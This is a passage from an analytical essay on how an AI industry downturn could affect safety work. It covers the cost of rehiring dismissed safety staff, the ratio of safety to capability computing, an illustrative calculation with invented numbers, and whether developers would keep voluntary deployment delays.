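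A shortage of money would limit this movement more than a shortage of talent. If three developers each dismissed 50 safety staff, hiring all 150 at $600,000 each per year, including their computing costs, would take $90 million annually. METR's $71 million in commitments would cover less than ten months of that, and donors would also be poorer.

People who found no safety job would leave the field, most easily for ordinary software or finance. Foreign researchers in the United States on H-1B work visas would have to decide quickly, because they generally have up to 60 days to find another employer after losing a job. Some researchers would return when hiring recovered, but a dispersed team would not re-form by itself. Evaluators' knowledge of how a particular company's models and systems behave would lose its value within a year or so anyway, as newer models replaced the ones they knew.

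### Whether safety would gain relative to risk

A downturn could plausibly leave safety work better resourced relative to the danger. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. A shortage of money could slow that growth without anyone agreeing to it. Gan's reference developer gives safety research a tenth as much computing power as capability research. If a downturn cut computing power for safety research by a fifth and for capability research by half, the ratio would rise to about a sixth.

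This compares safety work with the research that creates new risks, but much of the danger comes from models already in use, which do not become safer when research slows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger and the safety effort both stand at 100 today. In a boom year the danger might rise to 150 and the safety effort to 130, leaving 0.87 units of safety for each unit of danger. In a downturn year the danger might rise only to 125 while safety fell to 80, leaving 0.64. The result depends heavily on the assumption that safety grows in a boom. If safety had stayed at 100 in the boom year, the ratio would have been 0.67, almost as bad as in the downturn. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for a developer that was neglecting safety anyway, and weakest for one that was expanding it, as Anthropic was in November.

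Progress in capabilities might also not slow much. Croucher argues that AI can thrive while many of the companies financing it falter, and a richer company that took over a struggling rival's researchers could continue their work.

A slowdown a company chooses is quite different from one its creditors impose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Anthropic used its six-week delay to move engineers into safety work. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to research more capable successors, though safety researchers can use the model as soon as the company clears it for internal work. Amodei called the delays costly, and a developer struggling to pay its suppliers would face pressure to drop such a waiting period.
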